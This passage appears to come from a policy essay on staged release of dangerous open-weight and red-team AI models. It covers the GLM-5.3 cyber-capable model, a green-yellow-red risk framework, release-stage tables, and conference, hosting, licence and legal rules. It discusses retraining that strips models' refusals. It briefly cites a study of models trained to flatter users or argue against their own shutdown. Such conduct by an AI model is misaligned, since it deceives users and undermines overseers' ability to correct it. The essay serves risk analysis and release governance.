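Delaying a release does not by itself give anyone a reason to change the decision. AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) listed six models that were unreleased in early April 2026. Their developers all gave much the same explanation, that they were still refining the model and would release it eventually. Outsiders couldn't tell what had to happen before release, or whether anything could prevent it.

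Each stage needs a question the developers can't yet answer, a measurement that will answer it, and a rule for continuing or stopping, written down in advance. For example, the developers may not know whether further training would make their model more dangerous. They could give two outside teams a month to train it further on the developers' machines, and commit to ending the release there if either team raises the model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities by more than 5 points.

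### GLM-5.3, August 2026

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a coding model with 753 billion parameters, but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face's staff had used to reconstruct the attack on them in July, and all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber ability developed "faster than we expected".

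Accounts differ on how far Z.ai should have expected GLM-5.3's cyber skills. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports the company's explanation that the skills appeared as it trained the model on longer and more varied software work. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically let the model practise cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests both are partly right, reporting that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but that the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. A developer that trains for a dangerous skill, even partly, could plan its release stages before training starts.

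Z.ai published these scores:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find flaws in source code and confirm them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn real flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Attack tasks completed in two hours / six hours | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 |

Baptista and Chen of Reuters noted that nobody had independently verified the results. They attributed the last column to Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted, while the model card labels it Fable 5. GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is too small to mean much, because the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points with 1,507 tasks. The jump on ExploitBench is much larger, and that benchmark tests the skill that matters more to an attacker.

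During the two weeks, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for partners and verified users. Other people could also use the model. According to SemiAnalysis, access was initially through Z.ai's API, its coding subscription and its programming tool. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.ai, however, say that vetted partners evaluated the model before API access began. Any delay before API access was probably short, because the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published a score for GLM-5.3 by August 18.

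Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged in its launch post on X that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), a report for the German site KIberblick. Cornelißen writes that Z.ai had missed its announced date, but August 28 was exactly two weeks after the launch, about what the company had promised. Once a developer has announced an end date, a test can stop the release only if someone is prepared to miss that date.

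Z.ai disclosed a good deal about the model's abilities. The card gives the time limits, the testing software and the precautions against cheating, such as blocking most of the internet during the cyber tests. However, the main cyber scores were already public on launch day, and the card doesn't cover the two weeks that followed. It doesn't name the partners, describe what they found or specify what result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private. It also doesn't mention tests of a version with the refusals removed or with extra training in cyberattacks, though Z.ai may have run such tests privately.

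Z.ai kept one formal control. GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT licence, but noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that under the new licence, a business whose group has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a security review before selling access to the model. Z.ai decides the scope of the review. This condition might influence a few giant cloud providers, but it won't affect a criminal who runs the model on his own server. The model's page later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

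### The green, yellow and red zones

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds before. Giving a public justification is an improvement on the vague promises of April. Concordia AI then wrote a risk framework with Z.ai that uses GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.

The framework sorts models into three zones:

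| Zone | Judgement | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people strip or retrain | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring of their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take further precautions | Restrict or stage the release, for example through vetted access, or an API while the developer evaluates releasing the weights |
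| Red | The model crosses a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, for instance in biological weapons or cyberattack | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again; if the weights are already out, rely on hosting sites and others to limit the damage |

Tse and colleagues recommend assigning a model to a zone by an overall judgement, rather than a score, of four things: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after an attacker has retrained it, and how well society can withstand the harm. If society's defences improved, an unchanged model could therefore move from yellow to green. They also want developers to retest a model whenever the form of release changes. In a staged release, developers would retest before each stage, and could then account for both new defences and new ways of drawing out the model's ability.

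A base model belongs in the green zone only if maliciously retrained versions of it are acceptable too, and a red-team model is one of those versions. If its makers find it too dangerous to publish, that is some evidence that the base model should not have been in the green zone. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the base model's developer can reasonably expect few attackers to have the skill to make such a version, whereas publishing one would give it to everyone.

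GLM-5.3 seems to have been treated first as a yellow model and then as a green one. Better safeguards can hardly explain the change, since Tse and colleagues warn that a few steps of further training can often remove refusals. Reassuring test results might explain it. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but their description of the case includes no results. They also call a worst-case test with hostile retraining necessary before an open-weight release, but they don't say whether GLM-5.3 had one. Z.ai made the model, ran the release and helped write the standard, so the standard's use of GLM-5.3 as a good example shouldn't count as an independent endorsement.

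### Stages for a red-team model

A developer staging an ordinary product expects to reach full release. The makers of a red-team model should expect to stop earlier, because each stage may give outsiders all the evidence they need. A possible plan, with invented limits, is:

| Stage | Question to answer | Measure | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for everyone | Does anyone need more evidence to check the claim? | Requests that name the claim and the missing evidence | At least one request that a better summary couldn't satisfy |
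| Raw outputs for reviewers | Are the grades right? | An outside expert regrades 60 answers chosen at random | No more than three errors; otherwise regrade the whole test and correct the summary first |
| Hosted access for vetted researchers | How dangerous is the model, and how much of the danger is new? | Outside teams' scores, compared with the best public model after similar effort | A lead of less than 5 points over the public model |
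| Weights for everyone | None that could still change the decision | None | None |

Three errors in 60 grades are still compatible with a true error rate of about 12%, so a project whose conclusion depends on small differences should ask for a larger sample. The makers should judge the model's lead over public models by the top of the margin of error. If they measure a lead of 2 points with a margin of 4, the real lead could be 6, and the weights should stay private.

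The comparison also has to be fair, because it is meant to measure marginal risk. The gpt-oss study was weaker because it gave the rival models no extra training. To avoid this weakness, the outside teams should at least remove the public model's refusals and give it the same tools.

Hosted access is a good time to measure a model's abilities, but too few people have access for developers to learn much about misuse. Suppose that one in every 10,000 people who download a model intends harm. A random group of fifty would include such a person only about 0.5% of the time, and vetting should lower the chance further. Among 400,000 downloaders, about 40 would intend harm. A year without misuse by fifty approved researchers is therefore almost no evidence of what the public would do with the weights.

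The plan should include a date for each decision and a default in case nobody makes it. If the reviewers are late or the comparison never happens, the release should stay at its current stage. If the next stage instead began unless someone objected, a dangerous model could be published because too few staff were available to review it.

Makers can skip stages whose questions already have clear answers. For an ordinary helpful-only version of a popular small model, a year of vetted access would mostly waste the reviewers' time. Makers have more reason not to skip stages for a model with new dangerous skills, which is also less likely to reach the last stage.

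### How waiting changes the risk

Some makers may hope that time will do the work for them. Public models keep improving, so a red-team model's advantage should shrink even if it stays on a server. If C is its score and B(t) is the score of the best public model at time t, then

lead at time t = C − B(t), or zero once the public model has caught up.

The summer of 2026 gives an example from cybersecurity. Suppose a laboratory had given GLM-5.2 extra training in attack in June and reached 50% on ExploitBench, an invented figure. Using the scores that Z.ai reports for the public models, the lead would have changed like this:

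| Date | Strongest public model on this test | Its score | Lead of the red-team model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 25.6 points |
| July 27 | Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17.8 points |
| August 28 | GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | None |

The lead would have disappeared in less than three months. It might have been even shorter than the table shows, because attackers could have retrained the public models too.

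The makers should not expect the same speed elsewhere, since most of the change came from a single release. General estimates of how far open models trail closed ones, such as the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite, are also a poor guide to any one skill. The open model GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's general index, close to Claude Opus 5's 63, but trailed it by nearly 24 points on ExploitBench. A red-team model trained on unpublished laboratory data might keep its lead in biology for years, because no public model learns from the same material. The makers should measure the lead again before each decision and not assume that it has shrunk on schedule.

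The red-team model keeps all its capabilities after a public model catches up with it. Releasing it then adds little, because the public model can already do the same things, but a person with either model may still be able to cause serious harm. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after GLM-5.3's launch that open-weight models with cyber skills near the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His company sells closed models, so he isn't a neutral judge. If he is right, though, releasing the hypothetical red-team model would have become safe only in the sense that it added little to a total danger that had just risen.

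Absolute harm falls only if defences improve. In computer security, someone has to find a flaw, the software's maintainers have to fix it, and users have to install the fix. Suppose maintainers have fixed 60% of the flaws a model can exploit, and 70% of the affected computers have each fix. Then 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the openings are closed, and an attacker can still use the other 58%. If nobody does this work, waiting a year closes none of them.

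Z.ai did put some effort into defence. At the launch it opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios adds that more than 1,000 of them were of critical or high severity, and that maintainers could have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. This probably helped the public more than the refusals Z.ai trained into the model, because a repaired program stays repaired whatever an attacker does to the weights. But two weeks is very little time, given that security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Fixing known flaws also doesn't reduce a model's general skill, which an attacker can use to find flaws in next year's software.

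Defences against biological threats usually take even longer to put in place. If an AI laboratory finds that its red-team model can help someone get past DNA companies' screening, it could reasonably delay the release until the companies have updated their software. If the model helps with growing a pathogen, there may be no comparable fix to wait for, and the laboratory should not treat delay as a safeguard.

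### When nobody is willing to stop

The staged releases of GPT-2 and GLM-5.3 both ended in full release. They show the pressure to complete a staged release, though two cases are too few to show that staging is a formality. Z.ai had told customers and competitors that the weights would arrive in two weeks, so it would have had to explain a longer delay. Researchers with a red-team model face less commercial pressure, but they still want other people to use and cite their work. After three stages without an incident, withholding the fourth may look timid even if the model is dangerous.

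Another objection is that staging does not make the final release of the weights any easier to undo. Someone who downloads the weights after a year of careful stages can keep and modify them just as they could have on the first day. This is true, so staging is only worthwhile if something that happens during the earlier stages might prevent the final release or make it less harmful.

A rough calculation connects the two objections. Let q be the chance that the model is too dangerous to publish, and L the harm that publishing it would then do. Let d be the chance that the stages both reveal the danger and persuade the makers to stop, and c the cost of the delay, including research that other people couldn't do in the meantime. Then

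expected gain from staging = q × d × L − c.

If q is 10%, L is 100 units and c is 3, stages that would catch half of the dangerous models produce a gain of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 − 3 = 2 units. Stages that would catch only a fifth produce a loss of 1 unit. If the makers would release the model regardless of what they found, d is zero and the delay produces a loss of 3 units, unless defenders use the time to repair something. The formula leaves out false alarms, which would make staging look a little worse.

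The makers can raise d by improving their tests and by becoming more willing to act on the results. Outside teams should be able to train the model further during hosted access, because better tests help the makers notice the danger. Publishing the stopping conditions before training makes them embarrassing to ignore, and an outside committee that gets no credit for the release will find it easier to say no. A reader who suspects the process is a formality can ask the makers what plausible test result would have led them to keep the weights private.

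## Rules that bear on the choice

The makers of a red-team model mostly set their own conditions for release, but a conference can reject the paper, a hosting site can remove the files, the developer of the base model can attach terms to its licence, and governments can pass laws. A small research group mainly has to deal with the first three, because the AI laws in Europe and the United States apply mostly to companies that train very large models.

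### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist, answering each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and giving a short reason. Question 11 is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models that have "a high risk for misuse". According to the guidelines under the question, anyone releasing such a model should control its use, for example through usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. Restoring the filters would defeat the purpose of a red-team model, so its makers would have to control access.

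The question doesn't define high risk or say how strong the safeguards must be. The guidelines say that good safeguards are difficult and ask only for a "best faith effort". The answers in nine papers from 2025 and 2026 vary a great deal, though nine papers are too few to show what is typical.

Three papers answered "yes". The *DACE* (2026) researchers withheld the weights of their attacker model, removed operational details from the archive of attacks they published, and required anyone seeking the full archive to agree not to misuse it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) relies on a statement of acceptable uses in the documentation. *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025) cites only the licences that will come with its code. Only the *DACE* researchers kept anything from potential misusers, but a count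 of "yes" answers would treat all three papers alike.

One paper, *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), answered "no" and gave the reason as "Work is open-source and we are not the police." The paper concerns models with their refusals removed.

The other five answered "not applicable", which under the guidelines means that the paper poses no such risks. Some of these answers seem to have meant that the risky part wasn't being released. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models with hidden flaws, such as flattering users or arguing against their own shutdown. They wrote that they had not released any high-risk models and would not. The fine-tuned models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) were for evaluation only. *Finding and Reactivating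 Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) released no models or data.

Withholding a dangerous model is a strong safeguard, so these authors could reasonably have answered "yes". Answering "not applicable" lets them avoid explaining what they made, where they keep it and who could apply to see it. Offering two answers, one for "we made nothing dangerous" and one for "we made something dangerous and withheld it", would give readers more information with almost no extra work.

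The question can also miss unreleased models that readers could recreate from a paper. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, answered "not applicable" because they released none of their trained models. Elsewhere in the checklist, they write that their published settings are "sufficient to regenerate" those models. Their work is harmless, since their main language experiment was a game in which a model must keep a password secret. But the maker of a biology red-team model could truthfully give the same two answers while publishing everything needed to recreate it.

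### What the conference can enforce

NeurIPS also has rules that favour openness. Under its Code of Ethics, authors should release high-risk models with controls on their use, but also make code, weights and settings accessible so that outsiders can examine the work. Under the checklist's reproducibility question, authors must offer some reasonable way to check a result, which can be detailed instructions, a hosted model or a copy of the weights. If the main contribution is a new model, readers should be able to use it or rebuild it. For closed models, the guidelines allow authors to limit access to registered users. They also list gated release as one way to reduce harm.

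A red-team project could therefore meet the conference's standards by giving vetted researchers hosted access to the model. If the red-team model was the paper's main contribution, publishing only a summary, with no way to access the model, would be harder to defend. If the contribution was a new way of measuring risk, the authors could withhold the model and publish enough detail for others to apply the method to a harmless model.

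Enforcement is mostly lenient. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harms. Reviewers can refer a paper to an ethics committee, which can comment on it but can't reject it. Program chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases, however good the science. For breaches of the Code of Ethics, they can also revoke a paper's published status, inform the authors' institutions and impose sanctions at future conferences.

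These penalties would hurt a doctoral student more than a large company, which can publish on its own website. They also tend to come too late to prevent a release. NeurIPS allows authors to post a preprint before or during review, so a group could publish its weights in May and receive an ethics reviewer's objection in July. The conference could then reject the paper, but downloaded copies of the weights would remain in circulation.

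Authors can show reviewers material they don't want to publish, since reviewers must keep submitted code and data confidential. Files are limited to 100 megabytes, which is too small for the weights of a large model but enough for the raw outputs. The 8,000 long answers in the earlier example, at 2,000 tokens each and about four characters per token, would take up about 64 megabytes before compression. But an ordinary reviewer hasn't gone through the checks that a vetted researcher would, and may know nothing about biology. If a paper has dangerous answers, its authors should probably send only harmless examples and offer the rest to a reviewer with the right background.

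### A proposal for confidential review

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, think the present rules let researchers make their most consequential claims with the least evidence. They propose three levels of disclosure:

| Level | When it applies | What the authors share | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
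| Public | Publishing the material wouldn't materially raise the risk | Prompts, code, grading rules and model version, with enough instructions to rerun the test | Anything the evidence supports |
| Controlled | Publishing would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The material itself, with a private panel or approved auditors; a summary and reasons for redactions, with everyone | A strong but qualified conclusion |
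| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only; not that a model is safe enough to release |

The last row would change current practice most. If a company submitted a paper like OpenAI's gpt-oss study to NeurIPS under this system, it would have to let a panel examine the private evidence or stop using the result to justify a release.

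These rules are only a proposal for now, but they would apply to small groups too. They cover models trained with very large amounts of computing and any paper that reports a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons or autonomous cyberattack, whatever the result. Nearly every serious red-team study would be covered, including one by two students with an 8-billion-parameter model. The students could use the confidential panel only if someone had set it up and paid for it, and the plan for sharing the bird flu papers failed at that step. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a network of secure hosts and a gradual introduction of the rules.

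### Hosting sites

A hosting site can act faster than a conference because it holds the files. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an outside archive and analysis of the site's terms, reports that Hugging Face may remove content or suspend an account at its discretion. Before uploading anything, users must try to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. A user who objects to a removal can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute body.

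Hugging Face's policy on computer security could cover a red-team model. As ConductAtlas quotes it, the policy restricts content designed to "gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model with extra training in attack arguably fits both descriptions, although its makers would reply that they designed it to measure risk. That argument might not protect the model, because another clause lets the site moderate material outside its listed categories. The thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face suggest that the site doesn't treat removing refusals as a violation in itself.

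Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that the site works with a security firm to scan models for malicious code. Such scans protect users from viruses hidden in the files they download, but don't show whether a model can explain how to grow a pathogen. eSafety also mentions reports of users uploading models that can produce non-consensual sexual material, although the site says it removes models that break its rules.

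GitHub, where researchers usually publish code, has clearer rules. It allows material with both good and bad uses, and supports posting research into software flaws and malware. It forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks, for example to deliver malicious programs or control hijacked machines. A team could therefore publish its cyber evaluation code there, even if a criminal might learn something from it.

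Hugging Face normally lets a model's makers decide whether to gate it. If they gate it, Hugging Face grants access only to individual users, not to whole organisations, so a laboratory with ten people would need ten approvals. This suits a red-team project because the makers would get a more accurate count of the people with a copy, provided that colleagues don't share the file.

A ban on one site can also send models to another. Payment processors pressured the model-sharing site Civitai into banning models that imitate real people, many of which its users had used to make non-consensual pornography. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on Discord to download the models and upload them again to Hugging Face. They had begun before the ban was official, and Civitai then gave the original uploaders a short time before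 removing the models. A site that finds a dangerous red-team model should therefore remove it before explaining why.

### Licences on the base model

Anyone who makes a red-team model from public weights is bound by the licence on those weights. Özcan and colleagues explain that traditional open-source licences such as MIT and Apache mostly deal with copyright and redistribution and don't forbid particular uses. For example, the MIT licence on GLM-5.2 allows anyone to modify the model and publish the result, including a version with its refusals removed.

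Some developers set their own terms. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.3 bans intentionally removing safety measures, with no general exception for research. The Financial Times removed the model's safety measures anyway, and hobbyists have published modified copies. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue or to ask a host to remove a file, but the developer has to find the person responsible and decide that the case is worth the money.

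Such a ban therefore deters honest people most. A university has a legal department, a public address and a reputation, so it may abandon a project that an anonymous uploader could easily finish. A developer that wants outsiders to test its models could solve this by adding a sentence to the licence that permits safeguard removal for safety research and requires researchers to keep any dangerous version private. Until more developers do so, a careful team should choose a base model with a permissive licence or get written permission.

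Terms of use can also restrict the release of raw outputs. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) left the models' raw responses out of its public package pending a review of the terms on redistributing them. A red-team project that compares its model with several commercial ones would have to review each company's terms.

### European Union law

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that places a general-purpose model on the European market is its "provider" and has duties such as documenting it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies the model can also become a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

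For the larger gpt-oss model, a third of the training compute would be 700,000 chip-hours, or about $1.4 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. This is an approximation, because the official measure is arithmetic operations. Removing a model's refusals uses a tiny fraction of that compute, and even the biology version might have stayed below the threshold.

Training compute is a convenient measure for regulators but a poor guide to danger here. A company that spent $2 million training gpt-oss to write better Portuguese would exceed the threshold, while a team that spent $20,000 training it on rare virology data would not.

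The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A red-team model kept on an internal server, or shared with a few approved scientists, seems to qualify. Whether the exemption would still apply if the weights were published is less clear, because the makers can't limit strangers to research. A small team that published its weights would probably still fall below the one-third threshold, so it might not need the exemption.

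The EU AI Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must evaluate their models with methods that reflect the state of the art. Training gpt-oss, the subject of the best-documented red-team study of an open-weight model, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations if OpenAI's chips ran at 40% of their top speed. That is less than a third of the threshold, so the Act wouldn't presume that gpt-oss poses systemic risk.

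The EU's Code of Practice addresses red-team versions of models above the threshold. Companies that sign it agree to give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. This could help outside teams a good deal, but signing is voluntary, and each company writes the criteria for choosing evaluators. Özcan and colleagues point out that the Code also recognises how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release, and puts more weight on precautions beforehand.

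### United States law and foreign researchers

When Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2025, the United States had no enforceable federal rules specifically for open-weight models. President Trump had revoked President Biden's order on reporting and safety standards, and the main federal guidance on managing AI risk was voluntary. States have since passed laws. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties fall on large developers. A university that retrains a small public model is far outside the law's intended scope.

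Export controls could matter more to a small group, and they may favour public release, the riskier option. US export rules have long excluded most software and information that is already public. The exclusion doesn't cover weights that a laboratory sends privately to an approved scientist in another country. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export.

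Whether export controls apply to a red-team model depends on its contents, destination and users. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and exempted published weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The position can still change suddenly, as it did in June 2026, when an order made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals. A project that plans to admit foreign researchers should ask its institution's export office before accepting applications, and shouldn't publish the weights just to avoid the paperwork.

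### Legal protection for safety researchers

Researchers who test commercial models risk losing their accounts and could, in principle, be sued. In 2024 a group of them proposed a voluntary "safe harbour", under which AI companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. That October, the US Copyright Office declined to back a proposal to exempt such research from the law against bypassing technical locks, largely because the obstacles came from companies' control over accounts and not from that law.

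When signatories to the EU's Code of Practice give independent evaluators access to a model, they agree not to retaliate against them for testing it or publishing the findings. In return, the evaluators must avoid endangering public safety, protect users' data and follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. METR worked on gpt-oss under weaker terms, since OpenAI had to approve its write-up.

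Teams that work with open weights need this protection less, because they can run the model on their own machines and have no account to lose. Their main legal risks come from the licence and from what they publish. The safe harbour and the Code both concern testing and reporting, so neither would protect a group that put a dangerous red-team model online if someone later used it in a crime.
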